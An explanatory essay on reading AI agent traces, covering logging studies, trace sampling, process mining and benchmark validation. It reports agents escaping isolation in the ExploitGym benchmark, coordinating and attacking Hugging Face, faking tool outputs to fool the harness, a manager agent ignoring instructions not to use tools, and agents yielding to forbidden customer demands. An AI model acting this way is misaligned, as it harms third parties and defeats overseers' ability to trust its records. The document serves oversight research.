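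*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by coding agents with 3,276 by people in the same repositories. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the repositories, and used the error level at a similar rate to people in about half. At the info level, which developers use for normal events, people logged more than agents in 24.7% of repositories. A manual check suggested that this was partly because people more often write messages such as "operation completed". People also logged more inside loops in 32.5% of repositories. The gaps are modest, and agents' smaller changes explain part of the difference in log density. If the pattern holds, code written by agents will log successes slightly less often than code written by people.

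Instructions to add logging had little effect. Ouatiti and colleagues found 41 agent pull requests that came with such an instruction, and the agents complied in five. For 36 of the 41, the instruction was in a general file in the repository, which the agent may never have read.

Even when a success and a failure both leave a message, the failure often gets more detail. In the test repair, the trace gives the wrong total from the first test but only "passed" for the second. The reader can infer the second total because the test requires exactly 10.50. If the test accepted any total within five cents, the reader could not tell from "passed" whether the repaired program was right or four cents off. Many programs deliberately keep more detail about failures. They hold detailed messages in memory for a short time and write them to storage only if an error follows, so the detail about successful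 runs is lost.

### Which traces a company keeps

Full traces take up space, so companies often keep only a sample. The simplest method picks runs at random as they start, which gives a fair picture of the whole but loses most of the failures. In tail sampling, a collector holds the spans in memory until the run ends or a set waiting time has passed, then checks the trace against rules. Typical rules keep every trace with an error, every trace slower than some limit, and a small random share of the rest.

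This suits web requests, which end within seconds, better than agents that work for an hour. If the collector waits only a minute, it decides before most of the run has happened, and an error in the fortieth minute comes too late to affect the decision. Engineers can lengthen the wait, but then the collector has to hold many unfinished runs in memory.

Tail sampling also changes what the archive appears to show. Suppose the repair agent makes 10,000 runs, 3% of which fail, and the company keeps the traces of all the failed runs and 1% of the successful ones. Suppose also that the agent rereads its edited file before submitting in 40% of the failed runs and 60% of the successful ones.

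| | Failed runs | Successful runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took place | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Agent read the file again | 120 | 5,820 | 5,940 (59.4%) |
| Kept in the archive | 300 | 97 | 397 |
| Kept, and agent read the file again | 120 | 58.2 | 178.2 (44.9%) |

The number of successful runs in the last row is an average over many possible samples, so a real archive would contain a whole number near 58. Failures make up 3% of the runs but 75.6% of the archive. Someone who counts traces in the archive would therefore conclude that the agent usually submits without a second look, when it usually takes one.

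Analysts can correct this bias by weighting each kept run by one divided by its probability of being kept. Failures are always kept, so each counts once, while successes are kept with probability 0.01, so each counts as 100 runs. The corrected share is (120 × 1 + 58.2 × 100) / (300 × 1 + 97 × 100), or 5,940 out of 10,000, which is the true 59.4%. Comparing failed with successful runs needs no weights, because all runs within each group had the same chance of being kept, so the 40% for failures and the 60% for successes can be read directly from the archive.

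The correction makes the estimate less precise. The figure for successes now rests on 97 runs, so the 59.4% has a 95% margin of error of about ±9.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 397 runs would have reduced the margin to about ±4.8 points, but it would have contained only about 12 failures.

Weighting also can't recover runs that nobody kept. If ten of the 9,700 successful runs solved the problem in an unusual and clever way, there is a 90% chance that the archive contains none of them. If it contains one, weighting counts that run as 100, ten times too many. The method fails entirely if the company keeps no successes, because then no kept run can represent them. It needs the true probability that each run was kept. If an engineer changed the rate from 1% to 2% mid-month and the traces don't record which rate applied, nobody can compute the right weights. Weighting also can't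 fill in details that the instrumentation recorded only for errors.

### Observability in code that agents write

In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether agents build software that can be understood from its records. For the first of the study's two main parts, they collected 1,223 functions from 10 open-source and 8 industrial systems, all with logging, tracing or metrics code that people had written. They deleted that code and asked agents to restore it, with access to the rest of the repository. One score compares where the agent put its statements with where the originals had been. Another compares the words in the statements, such as variable names and error codes. Both are F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's output that was right with the share of the original that it recovered, and 1 is a perfect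 match.

In the second part, agents worked from 200 written specifications to build complete microservice systems, in which many small programs cooperate over a network. Tao and colleagues ran the systems and injected 13 kinds of fault, such as stopping a database or shifting a clock. They then searched the logs for explicit evidence of each fault, 1,615 per model.

| Model | Placement score | Content score | Faults that left a signal | Same, only systems that ran | All faults, with guidance |
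|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.551 | 0.357 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.580 | 0.294 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.278 | 0.237 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

The two scores in the table come from prompts that did not mention observability. All three models were better at choosing where to put a statement than what it should contain. When the prompt asked for better observability, the agents wrote more than twice as many statements (4.9 per function instead of 2.1), but GPT-5.5's content score fell to 0.260 because most of the added statements did not match the original. Showing the agent examples from the same file raised the score to 0.383. The guidance in the last column was a set of principles that Tao and colleagues drew from about 200 changes engineers made after real failures.

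Tao and colleagues conclude that agents recognise where records belong but don't know what a record should contain. The first part of the study supports this fairly well. The fault results are harder to interpret. Between 46 and 64 of each model's 200 systems did not run, and their faults count as missed in the main figures. Some faults may also have had no effect worth logging. Networks routinely resend corrupted data, for example, and only 1.80% of the data-corruption faults left a signal. Most importantly, the study reports no results for human-written systems under the same faults, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. The two parts also rank the models differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the worst at restoring the original statements, yet its systems exposed the most faults.

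Tao and colleagues define observability almost entirely in terms of failure. They don't count a log line about a normal request as a signal, although the agents' systems wrote plenty of those, including status codes for requests that succeeded. The study did not examine whether someone could reconstruct a normal day's work from those lines. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that agents' logs help with diagnosis, but almost no information about their value as evidence of routine work.

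### What a recorded success means

All of these methods depend on distinguishing success from failure, and a record can show success in several ways. In the test repair, every tool call but one has the status "ok" or "passed", meaning that the call worked. The second test passed, so the program now meets one requirement. The developer then merged the patch, so a person accepted it. The sampling rules can use only evidence that exists when they run, so they would treat the repair as a success before the developer had seen it.

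A coding agent's patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still be one that a project's maintainers would reject. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, a run passes if the agent's patch satisfies two sets of tests, one for the problem and one for behaviour that worked before. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three such projects to review 296 patches from five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

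METR adjusted for disagreement among maintainers. The reviewers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The adjustment is imprecise, and METR's intervals leave out its uncertainty. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could score anywhere from 42% to 62%.

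The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code and, in some cases, for failing to solve the problem. They worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't claim that the agents could not have produced acceptable patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. OpenAI points out that tests can also reject a valid fix if they were written for a different one, and METR's reviewers found this for one problem out of 27.

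In the sampling example, suppose that a maintainer would refuse half of the 9,700 patches marked as successful. The archive would then contain the 300 runs that the system marked as failures and about 48 of the 4,850 unacceptable ones, which would be labelled as successes. An engineer who compared "failures" with "successes" would be comparing obvious failures with a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable runs. To separate the acceptable runs from the unacceptable ones, the company would have to add the developer's later decision to the trace by linking the run to the project's version control after the run ends.

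### The case for putting failure first

One reason to put failure first is that records take up storage. A long run may need 80 megabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 800 gigabytes, and the archive of 397 runs needs about 32. Log statements also take running time, but as Yuan and colleagues note in their study of failures, one that records a detected error takes none in the normal case, because the program never reaches it.

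Failures are also more urgent than successes. A failed server affects its users until somebody repairs it, and engineers often can't reproduce the problem, so the log may be all they have. In one case from the same study, the web proxy Squid kept running out of the handles it needs to open files and connections. The developers exchanged messages with the user 45 times without finding the cause, then found it quickly after adding a log statement for an error that the program already checked for. Failures with a related log message took on average less than half as long to fix as those without one, although some may have been easier to fix. Investigating a failed repair requires the trace of that run, while any fair sample is enough to learn how repairs usually go, so it makes sense to keep a larger share of the failures.

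The last reason is privacy. Users are often reluctant to share the input that caused a failure, and they accept logs more readily if the logs record little beyond the state of the system. An agent's traces may contain whole emails and customer files, so a company that deletes 99% of its successful runs holds much less of other people's data. But the same concern applies to the content of the failed runs that the company keeps. Privacy also gives little reason to delete a list showing only which tools the agent called, in what order and with what status, and a company could keep such a list for every run.

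These reasons don't justify discarding every success, or keeping so few that the archive is misleading. If the company in the example kept 5% of its successes instead of 1%, it would store another 388 traces, or about 31 gigabytes, and the margin of error on the 59.4% figure would shrink from 9.5 percentage points to about 4.

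## Process mining on agent event logs

Process mining needs only a short list of each run's tool calls, with their order and times. Analysts use these lists to map how a process usually goes, and several research groups have now done this with AI agents. The map covers both successful and failed runs, so it should suit anyone who wants to learn from ordinary work. How much a reader can infer from the map depends on how the analyst built it.

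### Ten repairs on one map

Suppose the repair agent has worked on ten failing tests in the billing program. The event log has 42 rows, one for each tool call, with the run as the case, the tool as the activity, and the start time as the timestamp. The runs fall into three variants.

| Variant | Runs |
|---|---|
| read, edit, test, submit | 6 |
| read, test, edit, test, submit | 3 |
| read, edit, submit | 1 |

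To draw a directly-follows graph, the analyst counts how often each activity comes immediately after another in the same run. Each activity becomes a node, and each pair that occurs becomes an arrow labeled with its count.

| From | to edit | to test | to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| edit | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| test | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The 7 is the six runs of the most common variant plus the run that never tested. With thousands of runs, such a graph is much easier to read than a list of sequences. But it has only one node for "test", so it doesn't distinguish a test before the edit from a test after it. The graph also allows a run that goes from read to test to submit without changing anything, which none of the ten runs did, and a run that loops between edit and test any number of times.

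These extra paths are a substantial flaw. If a program generated runs by following the arrows in proportion to their counts, it would go from read to test 3 times in 10 and from test to submit 9 times in 12, so 22.5% of its runs would submit without an edit. Only about 59% of all its runs would match one of the three real variants.

Process discovery means building a model of a process from its event log. The directly-follows graph is the simplest such model. Other algorithms produce Petri nets, a notation that can also show that two steps may happen in either order or at once. Many algorithms drop links that look weak. The widely used Heuristics Miner scores the link from activity *a* to activity *b* as (*n*ₐᵦ − *n*ᵦₐ) / (*n*ₐᵦ + *n*ᵦₐ + 1), where *n*ₐᵦ is the number of times *b* directly follows *a*. Read to edit scores 7/8, or 0.88. No arrow has a higher count than edit to test, but it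 scores only 6/13, or 0.46, because three runs also went from test to edit. A separate rule for short loops can restore the link, so the analyst's settings may determine whether "test after editing" appears on the map.

Conformance checking compares a model with an event log. Fitness is the degree to which the model can reproduce the runs in the log, and precision is the degree to which the behaviour the model allows occurs in the log. The graph of the ten repairs has a fitness of 1, because every run follows its arrows. A common method of computing precision counts, at each step of each run, the activities the model allows next and how many of them were taken by at least one run with the same beginning. Summed over the 42 steps, the graph allows 74 activities and the runs took 59 of them, so its precision is 59/74, or 0.80.

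A fixed procedure of read, edit, test, submit has a precision of 1, because the only sequence it allows appears in the log. It reproduces six of the ten runs exactly, so its fitness is 0.6 if one counts whole runs. Analysts more often count the steps they would have to add or delete to make every run match the model, divide by the number they would need if no steps matched, and subtract the result from 1. Here four runs need one change each, compared with 82 changes if no steps matched, so fitness is 1 − 4/82, or 0.95. A report could therefore correctly state that 60% of the runs conform or that fitness is 95%.

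None of these figures measures the quality of the work. An analyst can't tell from the graph that the run without a test is faulty, because one of the graph's arrows comes from that run. To flag it, the analyst needs a rule from outside the log, such as a requirement that the agent run a test after its last edit.

### Cases, activities and labels

The analyst first has to decide what counts as a case. If a developer rejects a patch and starts the agent again on the same bug, treating each run as a case gives two short repairs, while treating the bug as the case gives one long repair with rework. The second is closer to the developer's experience, but the harness may not record which runs concern the same bug. Runs in which several agents work at once are also hard to represent as a single sequence, because sorting overlapping steps by start time puts unrelated steps next to each other. When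 part of the work happens in another organisation, the case may have no shared identifier.

The analyst also has to turn raw calls into activities. If every distinct command is its own activity, almost every run becomes its own variant. If all commands share one name, a text search looks the same as a test, as happened in the coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich described.

Naming activities is even harder when the record is a conversation. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the workflows of four customer-service agents, for an airline, a shop, a telecom company and a bank, using only their conversations and not their tool calls or code. A program, AgentEval, played the customer in 12 conversations of up to six turns with each agent, except the bank's, which had 16 conversations of up to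 ten turns. A language model read all the conversations, listed activities such as "request confirmation" and assigned one to each reply. AgentEval then built a directly-follows graph with the customer's actions on the arrows.

Lin and colleagues used the graph to test paths that no conversation had taken. For each node, a model wrote tests that first retrace the route to that point and then do something out of order, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered on average 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks that the agent should make. It covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer when the model received only a summary of the graph and did not work through it node by node. In one test, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The extra paths in a directly-follows graph make it a poor description of past work,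 but here they were useful as things to test. Another language model with access to the agents' code scored the runs. It classed 81 of them as having exposed a real fault, but Lin and colleagues could confirm only 43 by hand.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 traces that others had published for 21 benchmarks, and analysed 27,803 of them. They were looking for stable differences in how models work and did not draw a process map, but 100 of their measures are probabilities that one kind of step follows another, much like the arrows in a directly-follows graph.

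| Reason for removal | Runs removed |
|---|---|
| Model outside the study's list, such as a version trained for one task | 63,485 |
| Harness or task not identifiable | 2,169 |
| Record of the result only, without steps | 18,294 |
| Steps of several agents merged into one list | 2,162 |
| Fewer than five events or five steps, or no real action by the agent | 44,309 |
| Run that branched into alternative continuations | 1,452 |
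| Fewer than ten runs with the same model, kind of task and harness | 520 |
| Model with runs on only one kind of task | 33,529 |
| Sampling down to 30 runs for each such combination | 151,944 |
| **Runs analysed** | **27,803** |

The multi-agent and branching runs make up about 1% of the collection, though the true share may be higher because Zhao and colleagues counted each run under the first filter that removed it. Leaving these runs out makes sense for measures that assume a single line of steps, but it means the findings don't apply to teams of agents. The filter for short runs matters more for ordinary work, because the easiest successes are likely to be short. A repair that took four model calls, for example, would not have qualified. Zhao and colleagues also balanced successes and failures where they could, so the final set can't be used to tell how common any behaviour is.

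Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to give each of 947,383 steps up to three labels from ten groups, such as planning, reasoning and executing. They turned the labels into 211 measures per run and added 107 measures of word use. They estimated and removed the effects of task and harness, then kept the 79 measures that were stable for a given model, held across tasks and differed between models. Factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated measures, reduced these to six dimensions. Four concern wording, and the other two concern steps: "planful", for models that write what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate", for models that analyse each result before acting.

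Across the 80 models, the planful score correlated with task success (*r* = 0.38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success. The correlation doesn't justify this, because newer models were also more planful (*r* = 0.42) and may succeed more often for other reasons. The labels are also unreliable. One person labelled 56 of the steps that the labelling model had labelled, and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning. The labelling model marked planning in 22 steps and the person marked it in 11. The person marked 13 steps as using memory, and the labelling model marked none. Since the labels attach to phrases that the agent wrote, the planful score may partly measure how often an agent writes down its next step. The study gives good evidence that models differ consistently,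 but weaker evidence that the labels correctly describe how they differ.

### Intended and unintended branches

An agent may take different paths on the same input, and its developer will want to know which differences the instructions call for. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David ran a small calculator program 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. One agent broke the formula into operations, a second calculated with a tool for each operation, and a manager agent had instructions to delegate and never call tools itself. They treated each run as a case and used the agent's name joined to the tool's name as the activity. The main finding was that the manager did arithmetic itself in most runs, which would not have shown up if the activity had been the tool name alone.

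Fournier and colleagues drew two maps of the agents' calls. The Heuristics Miner gave the order and frequency of the calls. Causal process discovery used their times to infer which call depends on which, and marked the points where paths split. They call a split a decision point if the developer specified it and a variation point if it arises from the model's unpredictability. At the split they examined, either the calculator agent or the manager did the addition after the calculator had divided. They gave a language model this rule and the program's instructions and asked for a matching passage. The model's output identified the prescribed order of operations as a match, but noted that the passage doesn't mention the agents. The passage explains why addition followed division but not why the manager sometimes did the addition, and Fournier and colleagues advise the developer to look into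 that gap.

Fournier and colleagues then changed the program to give the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. After they also made its instructions stricter, only the calculator agent called tools. So the map helped them find a departure from the instructions and check the fix. The evidence comes from a toy program and a single formula, and they don't report how often the answer was correct. The manager may have reached the right answer faster by ignoring its instructions. They treat variation that nobody specified as undesirable from the start, which is the assumption Hollnagel criticises in Safety-I.

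They also calculate how many runs it takes to see a rare branch. If a branch occurs with probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% branch at least once. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the split in question, so the study would have needed about 418 more runs to reach that number. Ten repairs are far too few, because a path that the agent takes one time in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing among them.

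Analysts often remove rare arrows to keep a map readable. In the repair example, a filter that drops arrows with a count of 1 would remove the arrow from edit to submit, which is the only sign that the agent sometimes submits untested work.

### Comparing successful and failed runs

A map of all runs mixes successful runs with unsuccessful ones, so a natural next step is to split the log by outcome and compare the parts. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth did this with an agent that answers questions about the semiconductor industry by querying a database of linked facts. Its three tools search for an entry, describe an entry and run a query. For each version of the agent's instructions, they asked it 69 questions ten times each, giving 690 runs. They used standard process-mining software to draw separate maps for the successful and unsuccessful runs.

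After a search, the agent went straight to a query, without first describing what it had found, 14% of the time in unsuccessful runs and 9% in successful ones. Dorsch and colleagues rewrote the instructions to restrict these early queries and also told the agent about its limit of ten operations. The share of early queries fell from 10% to 5%. In a second round, they found that runs that alternated between exploring and querying scored higher, and added a guideline to alternate between the two. The scores below are F1 scores for the answers, and the number of links is the number of database connections the agent must follow to answer a question.

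| Question | Original instructions | Restriction on early queries | Guideline to alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two links | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three links | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four links | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Both changes helped on questions with up to three links and hurt on those with four. Dorsch and colleagues think that fixed steps made the agent more reliable but more rigid. That is plausible, but most of the differences are small and they report no significance test. They also tested the new instructions on the same questions that had led to them, so the gains might shrink on new questions.

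The first comparison has a weaker basis because the agent itself decided which of its runs were successful. It rated 69% of its runs as successes with the original instructions and 65% after the first change, although its answers had improved on every kind of question except the hardest. Dorsch and colleagues added the F1 score for the second round, and a company copying the method would do well to start with that score.

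### Order and dependence

In a process map, one step can often follow another without depending on it. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) measured how often consecutive calls depend on each other in 3,350 computer-generated conversations about travel planning. The conversations come with code that shows exactly which call uses the result of which earlier call, giving 15,775 dependencies. Treating every pair of consecutive calls as a dependency was right 58% of the time and found 91% of the true dependencies. Keeping only the consecutive pairs that recurred often, which is roughly what a filtered directly-follows graph does, was right 62% of the time and found 84%.

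El Yadouni and Li propose a stricter rule, which links call *a* to call *b* only if an argument of *b* contains a value that only *a* could have supplied. A simplified automatic version was right 93% of the time and found 94% of the dependencies. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the data marked shared values with matching tokens, which the order-based methods did not use. They also found that most of the accuracy came from choosing the most recent call that could have supplied the value, since the program was right only 40% of the time when it chose at random among the candidates.

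TraceCompiler uses the rule to turn repeated runs of one task into a mostly fixed program. It first groups traces by the similarity of their requests and steps. A language model following written instructions then removes retries and unused look-ups, checks the dependencies and writes a workflow, in which a model makes only the choices that can't be determined from the traces. El Yadouni and Li tried this on two tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In the first, which was to request money through the payment app Venmo, an agent had made 34 calls across three runs, and the workflow needed 11. They tested the workflow on each run in turn, allowing it only the ways of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one run, in which the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends and neither of the other runs had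 looked in the phone's contacts. The workflow stopped safely, without requesting money. El Yadouni and Li translated the workflow into code by hand and wrote rules to interpret the requests, so the result reflects their work as well as TraceCompiler's.

The second task involved a list of songs and a playlist, and TraceCompiler refused to produce a workflow. The log had merged the calls that show a playlist, add a song and remove a song into one activity, so it didn't show whether the agent was adding or removing songs. El Yadouni and Li don't know how often TraceCompiler would refuse across all 56 tasks in their collection.

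They did measure how much of the work in those 56 tasks looked unnecessary. In the median task, 51% of the calls either looked up a tool's documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call. This is a useful warning that frequent calls aren't necessarily important. But as El Yadouni and Li point out, the measure also counts some necessary work as waste, because a repeated call may check the effect of a change made in between. In the three repairs with two tests, the test calls are identical, so the measure would treat one of them as removable, even though the first test revealed the wrong total and the second confirmed the fix.

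### From the most frequent path to successful work

Six of the ten repairs went read, edit, test, submit, but this doesn't show that the path leads to success, because the only outcome in the log is that all ten runs submitted a patch. Suppose the developer later merges four of those six patches and all three from the runs that tested first. The longer path then looks better, but if the two rejected patches were spread at random over the nine, both would fall among the six 42% of the time. The paths may also belong to different kinds of bug, because an agent might test first only when the cause is unclear. In that case, making every run test first might gain nothing.

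Testing whether a path leads to success requires changing the path and measuring the result. When Dorsch and colleagues rewrote their agent's instructions, the pattern they had taken from good runs did not help on the hardest questions. El Yadouni and Li had claimed that their payment workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, because both appeared across their three runs. They withdrew the claim when the workflow passed all the checks in all three cases using only the phone's contacts. Their first attempt at a correction was also wrong, because their test program had left out part of a search. They note that traces record the path an agent took and not which paths would have worked.

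A departure from the usual path is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have skipped the test in the tenth repair because it was careless, because it had changed only a comment, or because the developer had told it that the test system was down. In Safety-II, adjustments like the last two are part of the reason work usually goes right. The event log has the same three rows in each case, so a conformance check would flag all three cases and a frequency filter would hide them all. The arguments of the edit and the developer's instructions might show which explanation is right, and both are in the full trace if the company kept its content. Someone checking ten repairs would have to open one trace, but at the same rate 10,000 repairs would mean opening a thousand, which is more than most teams could read without help from a language model.

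## Reading traces at volume

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a given weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 8 and 13 July the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading each item once, at 30 seconds apiece, would take about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts (traces that include the model's reasoning), many of which ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million tokens, reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than 30 working years.

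### How investigators read the Hugging Face record

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people tried to understand this record in six days. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies risks from AI. They worked at OpenAI's offices, and the company supplied the data and about $400,000 worth of model use. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but the three had not seen it when they wrote theirs.

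The investigators first had to establish which transcripts mattered. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. To test whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of each sender. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that its search had found roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

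For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages from the board. They traced 93 to the exact tool call that wrote them and six more to a likely agent, but could not trace the last one. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, since with 99 matches in 100 the true share could be as low as about 94.5%. But the method is good because it uses one record to check whether another is complete. A company could do the same with its repair agent by sampling merged patches from version control and looking for the runs that produced them.

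The investigators then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated entries and some random ones and wrote reports on them. These reports came to well over a thousand pages, which was again more than the investigators could read. For three of the twelve searches, they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

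The agents that read the traces also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had found ways to make a tool return something other than the command's real output. The investigators later added a search for this, but it also missed cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

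These fakes weaken the usual rule of trusting the harness's records over the model's statements, because here the harness stored a false result. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts with such fakes, over 7% of the total. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, describes all of them as easy-to-notice tests. In one, a command that should have paused returned the text SPOOFTEST at once. The investigators found no subtle or large-scale case, though they could not have detected a perfect fake.

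The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The test also over-represented stretches with many clock readings. Some transcripts ended early or were missing activity lost when an agent's environment was reset. The investigators don't know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but can't rule it out. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

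The finding that hundreds of agents worked together would hold even if many traces were misread. Findings of absence are weaker because a search can miss cases. The search for agents that thought of warning a human found three to six, none of which gave a warning, and that count is a minimum.

### Asking one question of every run

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of reading. The analyst settles the purpose, puts the logs in a database, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds a scanner, validates it and uses the results. A scanner is anything that automatically looks for a pattern in transcripts. It may be a simple text search or a language model, which is often called a judge when used this way.

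In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to find out whether a set of hacking puzzles had worked as a test, because models had scored unexpectedly low on it. They removed the incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts, and read some with low scores. Some agents had declined a step as too dangerous or stopped halfway, so the researchers narrowed the question to how often the models had refused. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways.

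They therefore wrote a rubric defining four categories for a judge to apply: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). At first the judge sometimes went on solving the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions. One researcher then labelled a validation set by hand, on which the judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

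Few questions will produce scores this high. Agents often refuse openly, which makes refusals easier to detect, and one person wrote all the labels, so the score doesn't reflect disagreement between labelers. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and gives the score for Sonnet 4 in the next. While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases and ran the judge on the validation set again. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends validating on cases that weren't used to develop the rubric, since a judge will look better on the cases used to correct it.

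Some of their advice applies directly to ordinary work. They suggest reading passes as well as failures, transcripts of different lengths, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. If a scanner reports only the cases it finds, somebody has to read a sample of the others to learn what it misses. Where people could reasonably disagree about a label, several people should assign it, ideally without knowing the scanner's answer or what the researcher expects.

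For the test repair, a few lines of code can check whether the agent ran a test after its last edit. Checking whether the agent understood why the total was a cent too low requires a judge and several people to label a sample, because developers would probably disagree about what counts as understanding.

### Faulty tasks in an airline benchmark

*Log analysis is necessary* used judges to check τ-Bench Airline, a well-known benchmark in which one model plays a customer and the agent under test has to look up and change bookings while following the airline's policy. The paper used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The score is the chance that an agent passes a task five times in a row, averaged over the tasks. If the agent passed *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose five of the *c* passes divided by the number of ways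 to choose five of the *n* attempts. An agent that passed nine attempts out of ten gets 126/252, or 0.5.

The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They used these to write a rubric, then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts, the policy and the answer key and asked them to judge whether a failure was the agent's fault or the benchmark's. The researchers then checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading had errors in eight. In one task, a passenger's date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent's tool returned. When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

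If both averages weight the tasks equally, the 25 faulty tasks averaged 1.6%, because the mean of 40.0 and 1.6 is 20.8. Agents almost never passed these tasks five times in a row, which is consistent with the benchmark marking correct actions as errors. But removing the 25 hardest tasks would raise the average even if nothing were wrong with them, so the higher average is meaningful only if the faults are real.

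The judges also looked for faults only in failed runs, because the rubric's first step told them to stop if the run had not failed. They could find faults that lowered scores but would have missed faults that raised them, such as an answer key that accepted a wrong refund. The corrected score may therefore be too high.

The researchers treated their own manual check as the truth and compared the judges with it. They later learned that a team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark by hand, and included that check in the comparison.

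| Checked by | Tasks flagged as faulty | Flags that the manual check confirmed | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 23 (92%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 24 (96%) |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 (83%) | 20 (80%) |

The judges missed very little but raised many false alarms. Asking two models does not remove this problem. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 of the same tasks, of which at most 23 were faulty by the manual check. An engineer who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted at least six false alarms.

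The transcripts also showed a difference between models that did not show up in their scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but a judge found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. This difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, though 13 tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

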